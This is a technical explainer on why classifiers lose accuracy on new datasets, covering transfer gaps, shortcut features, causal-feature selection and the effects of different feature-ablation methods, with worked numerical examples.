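# Explaining why classifiers lose accuracy on new datasets: what the features they rely on can and cannot account for

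## What a cross-dataset gap is and what would explain it

A classifier is a program that sorts inputs into a fixed set of classes, for example photographs into "car" and "no car". Its developers train it on labelled examples and then score it on other labelled examples that they kept out of the training. A cross-dataset gap is the difference between a classifier's score on the datasets that supplied its training examples and its score on a new dataset. Such gaps are common and often large, even when the task is the same.

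A dataset is usually modeled as a sample from a probability distribution P(X, Y) over inputs X and labels Y. Nobody can inspect this distribution directly. It represents everything that determined which examples the dataset contains and how they were labeled, including where the collectors looked, what they discarded, and who labeled the rest. Two datasets for the same task generally come from different distributions, which can differ in how often different inputs occur (covariate shift) or in how the labels depend on the inputs (concept shift).

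The usual test never leaves the familiar distributions. In k-fold cross-validation a researcher shuffles all the examples, cuts them into k equal parts, trains on all parts but one, tests on the part left over, and repeats until every part has served as the test. If the examples came from several datasets, the shuffle puts some of each dataset on both sides of the cut, so the score describes new examples from old sources. Leave-one-dataset-out testing (LODO) cuts along the borders between datasets instead. Given datasets D₁ to D_K, the researcher trains on all of them except Dᵢ, tests on Dᵢ, and does this K times:

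$$\text{LODO}_i = \text{score}(f_{\text{all but } D_i},\; D_i)$$

The two procedures can give very different results. In *When Benchmarks Lie*, Fomin (2026) built detectors of malicious prompts to language models and got an AUC of 0.996 from 5-fold cross-validation but 0.912 from LODO. (AUC is the probability that a classifier scores a random positive example above a random negative one; 0.5 is chance.) Fomin also identified features behind the detector's decisions, but we can't tell from the two scores whether those features account for the 8.4-point gap.

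Testing across datasets owes much to *Unbiased Look at Dataset Bias*, a 2011 computer vision paper in which Torralba and Efros complained that almost nobody published results from training on one image collection and testing on another. They first trained a classifier to guess which of twelve well-known collections an image came from. It was right 39% of the time, compared with 8% by chance, so the collections were recognisably different even though most aimed to sample the visual world as broadly as possible. They then trained car classifiers on each of six collections and tested each classifier on all six. Average precision, which measures how well a classifier ranks cars ahead of everything else, was 53.4% when training and test images came from the same collection and 27.5% when they did not.

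### One model on two test sets, or two models on one

An average like that mixes two comparisons. Let N be the new dataset, F a set of held-out examples from the familiar datasets, and f₋N a classifier whose training did not include N. The transfer gap is

$$\text{transfer gap} = \text{score}(f_{-N},\, F) - \text{score}(f_{-N},\, N)$$

This takes one trained model and two test sets. The held-out-dataset gap needs a further classifier, f₊N, whose training did include examples from N, though not the ones in the test:

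$$\text{held-out-dataset gap} = \text{score}(f_{+N},\, N) - \text{score}(f_{-N},\, N)$$

The held-out-dataset gap compares two models on the same test set. Subtracting it from the transfer gap cancels the score on unfamiliar data and leaves score(f₋N, F) − score(f₊N, N), which compares two models, each tested on familiar data. This difference is positive when N is simply harder than F.

The 2011 results show how much the transfer gap and the held-out-dataset gap can differ. The car classifier that Torralba and Efros trained on ImageNet, a large collection of object photographs, scored 57.4 on ImageNet and 11.4 on SUN09, a collection of whole scenes. That is a transfer gap of 46 points. But a classifier trained on SUN09 itself scored only 28.2 there, so the held-out-dataset gap is 16.8 points, and the other 29.2 come from cars being harder to detect in SUN09. The transfer gap can also hide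 a loss. Their ImageNet "person" classifier scored higher on other datasets (33.9 on average) than on ImageNet (20.7), but this isn't evidence of robustness, because two easy collections raised the average. On those two, classifiers trained on the collections' own data beat it by 22.9 and 17.4 points.

Calderon, Porat and colleagues (2023), in *Measuring the Robustness of NLP Models to Domain Shifts*, studied the same two quantities in language tasks. Their "source drop" is the transfer gap. Their "target drop" is a held-out-dataset gap in which the comparison model trains on the new dataset alone. Across seven tasks and more than 14,000 shifts, they measured how well the difference between the two home scores predicted each drop. For models fine-tuned on the task, this difference accounted for at least three quarters of the variance in the source drop on five of the seven tasks. It never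 accounted for more than 60% of the variance in the target drop, and on most tasks it accounted for less than 15%. Each drop shares a term with the difference in home scores, which builds in some correlation, but this affects both drops equally. A large transfer gap is therefore often mainly a sign that the new dataset is harder.

Differences in difficulty between datasets don't always explain the gap. In aspect-based sentiment analysis, where a model must find opinions about particular features of a product, one fine-tuned model's average score fell from 73.3 to 49.4 when it was tested on a different dataset from the one it was trained on. The average covers every pairing of datasets in both directions, so those differences cancel out, leaving a real loss of about 24 points.

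This is a reason to keep the test data fixed when isolating the effect of a shift. *WILDS* (Koh, Sagawa and colleagues, 2020), a benchmark of naturally occurring distribution shifts, gives the example of software that counts heads of wheat in photographs. Farmers in some regions sow wheat more densely, and densely packed heads are harder to pick out, so a model trained on European images might score badly in North America even if a model trained there would too. A fair comparison would train a second model on North American images only, but there are rarely enough of them. *WILDS* therefore replaces some of the training images with images from the test regions, keeping the training set about the same size. The model trained on the mixed set scored 63.3 on the test regions and the original model 49.6, a held-out-dataset gap of 13.7 points.

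Koh and colleagues also report a case where the gap went away under this treatment. The models used New York police records to predict whether a pedestrian stopped on suspicion of carrying a weapon actually had one, and their performance varied widely across racial groups and locations. Training specifically on the groups with the worst results did not reduce the differences. The differences more likely came from noisier data for those groups, possibly because of biased policing, so an account of what the model had failed to learn from other groups and locations would not have explained them.

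Holding the test set fixed still leaves some ambiguity. The model f₊N may do well on N because it has learned peculiarities of N that would be useless on any other dataset. The held-out-dataset gap would then be large even if f₋N had learned nothing wrong.

### The drop in the ImageNet replication

The best-known attempt to separate an accuracy drop into its components came from a replication that was meant to keep the distribution nearly unchanged. Recht, Roelofs and colleagues (2019), in *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?*, built new test sets for two standard image benchmarks, CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, following the original collection procedures as closely as they could. Accuracy fell by 3 to 15 percentage points on CIFAR-10 and by 11 to 14 on ImageNet, where the best model went from 82.9% to 72.2%.

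Let T be the old test set, a sample from distribution D, and T′ the new one, a sample from D′. With A for a model's accuracy, the drop splits into three parts:

$$A_T - A_{T'} = \underbrace{(A_T - A_D)}_{\text{adaptivity}} + \underbrace{(A_D - A_{D'})}_{\text{distribution}} + \underbrace{(A_{D'} - A_{T'})}_{\text{sampling}}$$

The original formula uses error rates, which only flips the signs. The adaptivity part is the inflation in accuracy from years of tuning models against one test set. The distribution part is the effect of D′ differing from D. The sampling part is chance variation in which examples were drawn for the new test set.

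Luck was easy to rule out because, with 10,000 new images, the 95% confidence interval on accuracy is at most about one point either way. Adaptivity can't be detected from a single model, so Recht and colleagues compared models from a decade of research. Later models had been through more tuning, so if tuning had inflated the old scores, they should have lost more accuracy on the new images. They lost less, with each additional point on the old ImageNet test set corresponding to about 1.1 points on the new one. As Recht and colleagues concede, this test would miss an adaptivity effect that was the same size for every model. By elimination, a change in distribution became their leading hypothesis, but that does not yet identify what caused the drop.

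### Features, and what a claim about them amounts to

Interpretability researchers start from the other end. They look for what the classifier responds to, and they have a small vocabulary for it.

A reliance feature is a property of the input, or a direction inside the model, that the classifier's output depends on. In statistics, *All Models are Wrong, but Many are Useful* (Fisher, Rudin and Dominici, 2018) similarly uses "model reliance" for how much a prediction model depends on a variable to achieve its accuracy. It uses this term instead of the looser "importance", which other statisticians also use when they study the world rather than a model.

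A shortcut is a feature that predicts the label in the training datasets but not in general. For example, if all the e-mails in a training collection happen to be harmless, a classifier can score well by labeling any text with a greeting and a signature as harmless. It will then mislabel malicious e-mails that have the same formatting.

Probes are small classifiers, usually linear, that take as input a larger model's internal activations, the list of numbers h that the model computes at some layer while processing a text. A linear probe computes w·h + b and compares the result with a threshold, so it learns only a direction w and an offset b. A probe that works shows that the activations contain the information needed for the classification, but it does not show whether the larger model uses that information.

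Single activations tend to respond to several unrelated things, which makes them hard to interpret. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a second network that rewrites h as a much longer list, z = σ(Wh + b), where σ sets most entries to zero. Each entry is an SAE feature. The autoencoder Fomin used has 131,072 features, only a few of which are active on any one input. Researchers hope that each feature corresponds to one readable concept, which they can identify by looking at the texts that activate it most.

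Ablation means removing or neutralising a feature and measuring the change in the classifier's output or score. For an SAE feature, this can mean setting its entry in z to zero. For a direction u of length one inside the model, it can mean subtracting the part of h that lies along u, which leaves h − (h·u)u.

With these tools, a researcher can often show that a model uses some feature X, but that doesn't imply that X explains a difference in accuracy between two test sets or two models. Suppose a classifier scores 95 on familiar data and 80 on a new dataset, and ablating X lowers both scores by ten points. The classifier relied heavily on X, but the gap is still 15 points. To show that X explains the gap, the researcher needs evidence that changing X, or its relationship with the label, would shrink it.

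### Predicting, diagnosing and explaining

The ImageNet drop passed through three stages of understanding that are easy to confuse, since each produces numbers that fit.

*Predicting* a gap means saying how large it will be. Recht and colleagues found that a straight line fits the ImageNet results closely: new accuracy = 1.11 × old accuracy − 20.2. For the best model, this gives 71.8%, close to the 72.2% they measured. Anyone could use the line to forecast another model's new accuracy from its old accuracy, but the line doesn't explain why accuracy falls.

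Diagnosing a gap means finding something that correlates with the errors. Recht and colleagues found that selection frequency did, which is the share of paid annotators who picked an image as an example of its class. They drew three new test sets from one pool of candidate images. When the average selection frequency was 0.93, accuracy rose by 2.1 points over the original test set; at 0.85 it fell by 3.2, and at 0.73 by 11.8. So images that fewer people pick are harder for the models too. But the test set with the 11.8-point drop was the one they had built to match ImageNet's selection frequencies, and by their measurements it did (0.73 against 0.71). On those figures, selection frequency could not be what distinguished the new images from the old. They also noted that selection frequency doesn't show which aspects of an image make it hard.

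To *explain* a gap is to identify a difference between the two sides of the comparison and show how much of the gap would disappear without it. Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues (2020), in *Identifying Statistical Bias in Dataset Replication*, did this by finding a fault in the matching. Only about ten annotators had judged each image, so the measured frequencies were noisy. The candidate images came from Flickr, a photo-sharing site, and generally had lower true frequencies than ImageNet's images, which had already been filtered. A high measured frequency was therefore more likely to be due to chance for a Flickr image than for an ImageNet image. As a result, matching on measured frequencies let in images that were harder to classify than those frequencies suggested.

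Engstrom and colleagues tested the theory by showing the images to new annotators, 40 for each image. The selection frequencies no longer matched: they averaged 85.2% for the original images and 80.7% for the replication. After the researchers corrected for the bias, only 3.6 ± 1.5 points of the original 11.7 ± 1.0 point gap remained unaccounted for. Roughly eight points can therefore be attributed to the difference in selection frequency, which the bias would explain. The corrected figure is a statistical estimate, since nobody rebuilt the test set with better matching and ran the models again. The explanation also concerns only the data, and doesn't show what the models were looking at in the harder images or which of their features led to errors.

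## When relying on a feature lowers accuracy on new data

Reliance on a feature produces a transfer gap only if the classifier's output depends on the feature, the feature's link to the label differs between the familiar dataset (the source) and the new one (the target), and nothing else in the model offsets the resulting errors. Interpretability methods mostly address the first condition. Feature attribution methods, for instance, estimate how much each input feature contributes to one trained model's output, and *Feature salience* (2026) notes that they are not intended to detect changes between datasets.

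### A classifier with two cues

Suppose that half the examples in each dataset are positive and that a classifier has only two binary cues. The core cue agrees with the label 80% of the time in both datasets. The shortcut, such as e-mail formatting, agrees with the label 95% of the time in the source but only 50% in the target. Within each class, errors in the two cues are independent.

Write the label y, the core cue c and the shortcut s as +1 or −1. Since the classes are equally common, the log-odds of a positive label in the source are a sum with one term for each cue:

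$$\ln\frac{P(y=+1\mid c,s)}{P(y=-1\mid c,s)} = c\,\ln\frac{0.80}{0.20} + s\,\ln\frac{0.95}{0.05} \approx 1.39\,c + 2.94\,s$$

The most accurate source classifier predicts +1 when this sum is positive and −1 when it is negative. The shortcut s has more than twice the weight of the core cue, so the sum always has the same sign as s. The core cue affects the classifier's confidence (about 99% when the cues agree, 83% when they disagree) but never its decision. The classifier is right exactly when the shortcut is right, so its accuracy falls from 95% in the source to 50% in the target, a transfer gap of 45 points. More source data or better training wouldn't help, because this is already the best classifier for the source.

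Relying on a shortcut can cause a transfer gap and still give higher accuracy on the new data. A classifier that used only the core cue would score 80% on both datasets, so following the shortcut is better when its agreement in the target is above 80%. If that agreement were 85% rather than 50%, the classifier that follows the shortcut would have a transfer gap of 10 points but would still score 85% on the target, more than the core-only classifier's 80%.

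The held-out-dataset gap depends on how much target data the comparison model is trained on. If a fraction t of its training examples come from the target, and the inputs don't reveal which dataset they came from, the shortcut agrees with the label in (95 − 45t)% of the training examples. When t exceeds one third, this falls below 80%, so the best classifier uses the core cue instead and scores 80% on the target, giving a held-out-dataset gap of 30 points. When t is below one third, the best classifier still uses the shortcut, so the held-out-dataset gap is zero even though the transfer gap is 45 points.

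Other features can also offset the error. If the classifier has three independent core cues instead of one, each agreeing with the label 80% of the time, their combined weight is 4.16, so they override the shortcut when all three contradict it. Source accuracy rises to 96.8% and target accuracy to 75.2%. The transfer gap shrinks to about 22 points, even though the shortcut has the same weight and fails just as often.

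Researchers have built datasets that work much like this example. In ColoredMNIST, handwritten digits are coloured so that the colour predicts the label, with a strength and direction that vary between versions. In *Target Conditioned Representation Independence (TCRI)* (2022), standard training methods were accurate on the versions where colour agreed with the label 80% or 90% of the time and did poorly on one where the 90% relationship was reversed. Adding another training version with a somewhat weaker link in the usual direction didn't solve the problem, but adding one with a reversed link brought the worst result much closer to the typical one. *An Empirical Framework for Domain Generalization in Clinical Settings* (2021) added artificial correlations to medical data. When the correlation was extreme, models trained in the ordinary way relied on it completely and scored below chance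 when it was reversed. Methods designed to generalise to new datasets helped significantly only in such extreme cases, and even then they performed much worse than a model trained without the added correlation.

### Reliance without a gap, and a gap without a shortcut

If the shortcut also agrees with the label 95% of the time in the target dataset, the same classifier scores 95% on both datasets. Its weights are the same as in the case with the 45-point gap, so inspecting the model can't distinguish the two cases. The feature may still be a shortcut, since it could fail on a third dataset, but it doesn't lower accuracy on this one.

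Such stability isn't unusual. A feature can predict a label because a third factor causes both, and *Feature salience* notes that such a correlation can hold across datasets when both causal links are natural phenomena, as can happen with biomarkers. *How Useful is Causal Invariance for Domain Adaptation in Finite-Sample Settings?* (Kostin, Jalaldoust et al., 2026) gives the example of predicting skin cancer from its causes and symptoms. One symptom appears differently in populations with different skin tones, but another may not. If the second symptom is consistent across populations, a model that uses it is as stable as one restricted to the causes and can be more accurate.

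Accuracy can also fall when there is no shortcut. Suppose the example has only the core cue, and the target data are noisier (blurred photographs, say, or badly transcribed speech), so that the cue agrees with the label only 65% of the time there. Accuracy falls from 80% to 65%, even though the classifier relies only on the feature it should. No classifier restricted to this cue could do better on the target data, so the held-out-dataset gap is zero. According to *Correct-N-Contrast* (2022), a model that relies on no spurious feature may also do worse on a new dataset because the style features of its training data are missing there.

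### Gaps that a list of features does not reveal

The drop from 80% to 65% could also occur if the core cue stayed as reliable as before but the target's annotators assigned the opposite label to a random quarter of the examples. The cue would then agree with the recorded label in 0.80 × 0.75 + 0.20 × 0.25 = 65% of cases, as it did with the noisy data. The classifier's features and scores are the same whether the inputs got worse or the labelling changed.

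Real differences in labelling are rarely random. *Abduction-Deduction Entanglement* (2026) describes panels of people who answer the same moral questions. Each person's answer depends on the question and on their values, and most people on one panel judge acts by their consequences, while most on another judge them by rules. A classifier that learned the first panel's answers from the wording of the questions would make errors on the second panel's, however well it captured their meaning. Labels can also differ because official rules do. *When Shift Happens* (Reddy, Rubio-Madrigal and colleagues, 2025) mentions models that predict whether a household receives food stamps. American states have different eligibility rules, so two households in different states can have the same recorded attributes but different labels.

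Harder examples can also cause an accuracy gap without any change in what the classifier relies on, as the densely sown wheat in *WILDS* illustrated. A fourth source is a decision threshold that no longer fits. Suppose that, in the original two-cue example, the shortcut stays at 95% in both datasets but some difference in format adds 2 to every log-odds score in the target. When the shortcut points to the negative class and the core cue to the positive class, the score moves from −1.56 to +0.44. The classifier now labels these examples positive, which is usually wrong, so accuracy falls from 95% to 87.5%. The AUC doesn't change, because adding a constant to every score preserves the ranking. The right repair is to raise the threshold by 2, which would close the gap, rather than to ablate features.

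### The test by Nastl and Hardt

If accuracy drops because the link between some features and the label changes, it seems sensible to train only on features whose link should stay fixed, and causes of the label are the natural candidates. Smoking damages health in every region, the argument goes, whereas the paperwork that accompanies ill health varies. Nastl and Hardt (2024), in *Do causal predictors generalize better to new domains?*, tested this idea on 16 classification tasks with tabular data on health, employment, education, social benefits and politics. Each task groups its examples into domains, such as regions or schools, and the models had to make predictions for a domain absent from their training data. The domains were regions of the United States for the income task and levels of education for the unemployment task. For the voting task, the new domain was the American South.

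Nastl and Hardt sorted the features by hand, drawing on published research and a medical practitioner's advice. They called a feature causal only if it almost certainly affects the label and it is hard to argue that the label affects the feature. The wider "arguably causal" set also includes features that plausibly affect the label, and features that both affect the label and are affected by it. Features that the label affects are anti-causal. Of the 25 features for predicting diabetes, they classified four as causal: education, sex, marital status, and whether the person had ever smoked at least 100 cigarettes. They classified body mass index as arguably causal, because obesity raises the risk of diabetes and insulin treatment can lead to weight gain, and high blood pressure and heart disease as anti-causal.

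Nastl and Hardt trained about 42,000 models for the main comparison, tuning them only on the familiar domains. Within error bars, models with all the features had the highest accuracy on all 16 tasks, both in the familiar domains and in the new one. Their transfer gap, which Nastl and Hardt call the shift gap and write with the opposite sign, was also significantly smaller than that of the causal models on seven tasks. Causal models had the smaller gap on only one task, hospital mortality, where they predicted the more common outcome for everyone. They did little more than this on seven of the 16 tasks. A model that gives everyone the same label relies on no feature, and its gap depends only on how much more or less common that label is in the new domain. A small gap alone is therefore weak evidence that a model has found the right features.

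Reddy and colleagues later used the same grouping of features on eight of the tasks. Their averages for XGBoost, a widely used method that combines many decision trees, give an idea of the sizes involved:

| Features | Accuracy in familiar domains (%) | Accuracy in the new domain (%) | Transfer gap (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Causal | 81.2 | 69.9 | 11.3 |
| Arguably causal | 84.8 | 76.7 | 8.1 |
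| All | 85.2 | 77.0 | 8.2 |

Most of the improvement comes from expanding the narrow causal set. Then adding all the remaining features gains XGBoost only 0.3 points in the new domain, and three of the other four methods that Reddy and colleagues tried did slightly better without them. Nastl and Hardt found that the gaps for all features and for arguably causal features were indistinguishable on 15 of 16 tasks. Their experiment is therefore much stronger evidence against using only the surest causes than for using every feature.

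More surprisingly, on all five tasks that had anti-causal features, adding them to the causal features improved accuracy in the new domain. Classifiers that used only the anti-causal features did no better in the familiar domains than always predicting the same label, and on two of the tasks they did extremely badly in the new domain.

Part of the reason is that many non-causal features remained predictive in new domains. Marital status and health insurance through an employer helped to predict income in new regions, although Nastl and Hardt knew of no direct causal link between either feature and income. They suggest that such features indicate a person's social and economic circumstances, which matter for income everywhere. Their more general explanation is that the best classifier for one domain is the best for all of them if the domains contain the same kinds of people in different proportions,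 and people with the same features have the same chance of a positive label everywhere. Modern methods come close to this classifier on tabular data, so leaving out features only moves them further from it.

### How well the defence of causal features holds up

Nastl and Hardt do not claim to have refuted the theory behind causal features, which makes a different promise. Let 𝒬 be the set of all distributions that arise from arbitrary interventions on the features, while the process that generates the label stays the same. The theory says that the causal predictor has the smallest worst-case error over this set:

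$$\theta^{\text{causal}} = \arg\min_{\theta}\; \sup_{Q\in\mathcal{Q}}\; \mathbb{E}_Q\big[\ell(Y, f_\theta(X))\big]$$

Here θ stands for the predictor's parameters and ℓ for its error on one example. In the two-cue example, the core-only classifier scores 80% no matter how often the shortcut agrees with the label, while the classifier that follows the shortcut could score 0% if the shortcut were always wrong. The core-only classifier therefore has better worst-case accuracy, but it is less accurate on every dataset where the shortcut agrees with the label more than 80% of the time. The guarantee also requires that the features include all the direct causes of the label.

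Defenders of causal features can therefore object that the shifts in the experiment were too mild. *On Domain Generalization Datasets as Proxy Benchmarks for Causal Representation Learning* (Salaudeen, Chiou and Koyejo, 2024) derives a condition for a benchmark to reliably test causal methods: non-causal correlations have to reverse in the new data or become weak enough relative to the noise. *Are Domain Generalization Benchmarks with Accuracy on the Line Misspecified?* (Salaudeen, Chiou and colleagues, 2025) argues that many popular benchmarks contain no such shifts. For example, *Spawrious* (2023) observes that the test images in a *WILDS* satellite-image task come from later years than the training images but don't reverse a spurious correlation.

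Averages may also hide some of the harm. Salaudeen, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Aggregation Hides Out-of-Distribution Generalization Failures from Spurious Correlations*, argue that mixing dissimilar target examples can make it look as though whatever raises source accuracy also raises target accuracy. For example, if the shortcut still agrees with the label 95% of the time in nine tenths of the target and 50% in the rest, the classifier that follows it scores 90.5% overall, compared with 80% for the core-only classifier, even though it does no better than guessing on the remaining tenth.

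The objection about mild shifts is correct in theory, and Nastl and Hardt's own simulations support it. Causal features did better only when the anti-causal features alone shifted, and shifted strongly. But this doesn't help anyone choosing features for a real task unless they know in advance that such a shift is coming.

In *A Shift in Perspective on Causality in Domain Generalization*, Machlanski, Riley and colleagues (2025) questioned Nastl and Hardt's choice of causal features. They noted that, in Nastl and Hardt's own plots, many features classified as causal had the largest concept shifts, while many non-causal ones had little or none. In the income task, place of birth and race were among the supposedly causal features whose relationship with income varied most between regions. A true causal mechanism should not vary like this, so they concluded that the classification was wrong or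 that unmeasured factors were affecting both the features and the label.

A further simulation generates the outcome as y = ax + s·(b·r) + noise, where x is the causal feature, r is a set of non-causal features, and s equals 1 in training. A model using all the features did better than one using x alone when s stayed at 1 in the test data, but worse when s was −1. If x and r are independent and centred on zero, changing s adds (1 − s)² times the variance of b·r to the squared error of the model with all features, while leaving r out adds s² times that variance. The model using x alone therefore has the lower error only when s is below one half. The simulation is weaker evidence about causality than it appears, because the equation generates y from r as well as from x. The two differ in that x's coefficient stays fixed, so the result supports choosing stable features, whether or not they are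 causes.

This reply is a better defence of the theory than of the practice. Researchers who want causal features will usually choose them from the literature and expert advice, much as Nastl and Hardt did, and if the reply is right, this method often picks unstable features. Checking for stability requires labelled examples from several domains, and researchers who have those can look for stable features directly.

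Reddy and colleagues give more weight to unmeasured factors. For example, a state's economic policies may affect both a household's income and whether it receives food stamps, yet not appear in the data. If such a factor differs between domains, even the link between a real cause and the label can appear to change. In one of their simulations, the outcome rises with the input within every domain, but a model fitted to the pooled data learns that it falls. A non-causal feature that reflects the hidden factor can correct much of this error, which would explain why extra features help. The simulations show that the mechanism works, but the evidence that it operates in the real tasks is weaker. For seven of the eight tasks, Reddy and colleagues estimate that the domain carries about 2 units of information about the label beyond what the inputs carry. Those estimates can't be right as they stand,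 because the domain can't carry more than 1 bit of information about a yes-or-no label.

Supporters of causal methods have reported similar results. In *Causally-informed Deep Learning towards Explainable and Generalizable Outcomes Prediction in Critical Care* (2025), the model did better with all variables as input than with only the causal ones. *CAFE* (2026), which uses estimated causal structure to guide the construction of new features, kept its advantage when the researchers made slight or moderate changes to the mechanism behind the label, but lost it when they made larger changes. Causal features therefore help when the other features' links to the label change a lot and the causal features' links do not.

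A few labelled examples from the target can help establish whether this is so. For linear regression, Kostin and colleagues proved that the number of examples needed to choose reliably between candidate sets of stable features grows as one over the difference in their target error. A small sample therefore can't identify the better set when the candidates perform almost equally well. Large shifts tend to make the difference large, so causal knowledge is most useful when the shift is large.

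The one clear exception in Nastl and Hardt's experiment was a feature they considered almost certainly causal. The task was to predict whether a student would answer a question correctly, and the feature was the skill being tested, such as rounding. Removing it raised accuracy in new schools. Nastl and Hardt did not explain this result. The mix of skills differed considerably between the training schools and the new ones, so the models may have had too few examples of some skills to learn how hard they were.

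## What removing a feature from a classifier shows

Nastl and Hardt tested the skill feature by training new models without it. Interpretability researchers more often disable the feature inside an existing model, because that is the model they want to understand. Both procedures count as ablation, but they can give different results for the same feature.

### Five ways to remove a feature

In the two-cue example, the classifier predicts the class from the sign of 1.39c + 2.94s, so the effect of each kind of removal is easy to work out.

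Setting the shortcut s to 0 leaves 1.39c, so the classifier follows the core cue and scores 80% on both datasets. This is its accuracy when the shortcut adds nothing to the sum. But s is always +1 or −1 in real inputs, and 0 is neutral only because it lies halfway between them. If the developers had stored the same cue as z, with 1 for positive and 0 for negative, the same classifier would be 1.39c + 5.89z − 2.94. Setting z to 0 would make every score negative, so the classifier would label every input negative and be right half the time. Like z, an SAE feature is 0 when inactive, so zeroing it makes every input look as if it lacks the feature.

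Mean ablation replaces the feature with its average over a set of reference examples. This shows how much the model depends on the feature's variation across examples, with its typical level left in place. If half the reference examples are positive, the average of s is 0 and the classifier scores 80% on both datasets, regardless of how the developers stored the cue. If nine tenths are negative, the average is −0.72. That adds −2.12 to every score, which is more than the core cue can offset, so the classifier again labels everything negative. The average of an on-off feature is also a value that no single input has.

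Resample ablation replaces the feature's value with its value from another example, chosen at random. Each value still comes from a real input, but the combination may not. For example, the malicious text of one e-mail can end up with the harmless formatting of another. The ablation shows how much accuracy depends on the feature carrying information about the example being classified. In the two-cue case, the classifier still follows the shortcut, but the shortcut's value now comes from an unrelated example, so accuracy is 50% on both datasets.

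Researchers face similar choices when they alter a model's inputs instead of its internal activations. In *BASED-XAI*, Hameed, Au-Yeung and colleagues (2022) compared several replacements for features in tables, including the median and a random draw from the training values. Models often represent a category as a set of columns, with a 1 in one column and 0 in the rest. Changing those columns separately can produce a row with two categories or none, so Hameed and colleagues always substituted a valid category. They also trained a model on shuffled labels to get a floor for performance. If an ablated model does worse than that floor, its inputs have probably become unnatural, since losing all its information would not take it below the floor.

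Projecting out a direction u, which leaves h − (h·u)u, shows how the model performs when its activations don't vary along u. This zeroes one coordinate, so it has the same problem with zero, and the researcher also has to find u. A common choice is the difference between the average activations of examples with and without the feature. When the feature is correlated with the label, this direction also points partly from one class to the other. In the source, c averages 0.54 when s = +1 and −0.54 when s = −1. With h = (c, s), the estimated direction is therefore proportional to (0.54, 1) instead of (0, 1). Projecting it out leaves a score of −0.16c + 0.09s. The classifier now predicts the opposite of what the core cue indicates and is right 20% of the time on both datasets. Refitting a linear classifier to the projected activations restores accuracy to 80%.

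Retraining without the feature shows how well a model could do if the feature had never been available. The feature is missing from both the training and test data, so removing it doesn't make the test inputs unlike the training data. Hameed and colleagues cite Hooker and colleagues, who used retraining to test explanations of image classifiers and argued that, without it, nobody can tell whether accuracy fell because the removed features were informative or because the inputs no longer resembled the training data. But the new model may rely on features that the old one ignored, so its score is weak evidence of how the old one worked.

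The outcome also depends on which part of the model the researcher retrains, and on what data. Deng, Lin and Yang (2026), in *BiasFlow*, studied classifiers that detect blond hair in photographs of celebrities, where few of the blond people are men. They grouped the photographs by hair colour and sex. One model, trained to minimise the loss on the worst-off group, was 86.3% accurate on its worst group. When they froze everything except the last layer and fitted a new last layer to the original, unbalanced data, accuracy on the worst group fell to 40.7%. When they fitted new last layers to balanced data, the models in the study reached roughly 79% to 84%. A probe could still predict the person's sex from the frozen features 92.5% of the time, although Deng and colleagues caution that this does not show that any of the last layers used it.

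The table gives the results for the two-cue classifier.

| How the shortcut is removed | Source accuracy (%) | Target accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Not removed | 95 | 50 |
| Zeroing, cue stored as −1 or +1 | 80 | 80 |
| Zeroing, cue stored as 0 or 1 | 50 | 50 |
| Mean of a balanced reference set | 80 | 80 |
| Mean of a set that is nine tenths negative | 50 | 50 |
| Value from a random other example | 50 | 50 |
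| Projecting out the estimated direction | 20 | 20 |
| Retraining without the cue | 80 | 80 |

All seven removals close the 45-point transfer gap, but four of them do so by making the classifier useless.

### The effect on the source minus the effect on the target

Let A_S and A_T be the classifier's accuracy on the source and the target, and A′_S and A′_T its accuracy after the ablation. The ablation's effect on each dataset is the accuracy it costs there: E_S = A_S − A′_S and E_T = A_T − A′_T. Subtracting one from the other and rearranging gives

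$$E_S - E_T = \underbrace{(A_S - A_T)}_{\text{gap before}} - \underbrace{(A'_S - A'_T)}_{\text{gap after}}$$

Removing a feature therefore shrinks the transfer gap by the drop in source accuracy minus the drop in target accuracy. If a researcher removes the shortcut and refits the two-cue classifier, accuracy falls by 15 points on the source and rises by 30 on the target, so the gap shrinks by 15 − (−30) = 45 points, which closes it completely.

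Both effects come from the examples on which the cues disagree, because the classifier's predictions on the others don't change. In the source, only the shortcut gives the right label on 19% of examples, and only the core cue does on 4%, so switching to the core cue loses 19 points of accuracy and gains 4. In the target, the same switch loses 10 points and gains 40.

An ablation on the source alone can't show any of this. Suppose the shortcut agrees with the label on p% of target examples. The ablation's effect on source accuracy is 15 points whatever p is, but its effect on target accuracy is p − 80 points. It therefore shrinks the gap by 95 − p points, which is zero when p = 95 because there was no gap to begin with.

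The two effects are also worth reporting separately, because closing the gap can lower target accuracy, as it does at p = 85. In the table rows where accuracy ends at 50%, the source effect is 45 points and the target effect is zero. The difference between them is 45 points, the same as for retraining, but target accuracy has not improved. Only a negative target effect shows that the classifier does better on the new data without the feature.

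The same arithmetic works for a held-out-dataset gap, with two models in place of two datasets. The researcher removes the feature from both f₊N and f₋N and tests both on N. If more than a third of f₊N's training examples came from N, it already follows the core cue, so zeroing the shortcut doesn't change its accuracy. Zeroing the shortcut in f₋N raises its accuracy by 30 points. The accuracy lost is therefore 0 points for f₊N and −30 for f₋N, and the difference, 0 − (−30) = 30, is the whole held-out-dataset gap. This comparison is easier for properties of the input than for internal directions, because a direction found in one model may have no counterpart in a model trained separately.

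### When removing a feature changes nothing

Now give the classifier a second copy of the shortcut. Perhaps the greeting and the signature in the e-mails always occur together, so that s₁ = s₂ on every example. The data then determine only the sum of the two weights, 2.94. If training splits it evenly, the score is

$$1.39\,c + 1.47\,s_1 + 1.47\,s_2$$

Zeroing s₁ leaves 1.39c + 1.47s₂, which still has the sign of s₂, so accuracy stays at 95% on the source and 50% on the target. Zeroing s₂ instead has the same result. A researcher who tested the copies one at a time would conclude that neither matters. Zeroing both leaves only the core cue, which gives 80% accuracy on both datasets and closes the gap.

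Retraining doesn't help with this, because a model trained without s₁ gives s₂ the full weight of 2.94 and makes the same predictions as before. A finer measure than accuracy can help if the model isn't retrained. When the core cue contradicts the two copies, zeroing one of them shrinks the absolute value of the score from 1.56 to 0.09, which is almost enough to change the label.

Philosophers call this situation, in which several causes are each sufficient for the same result, *overdetermination*. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) argues that it is common in neural networks and is a main reason different causal analyses of one network can produce incompatible explanations. The obvious remedy is to remove features together, but the number of combinations grows quickly. The autoencoder in Fomin's study of prompt detectors has 131,072 features, and therefore about 8.6 billion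 pairs.

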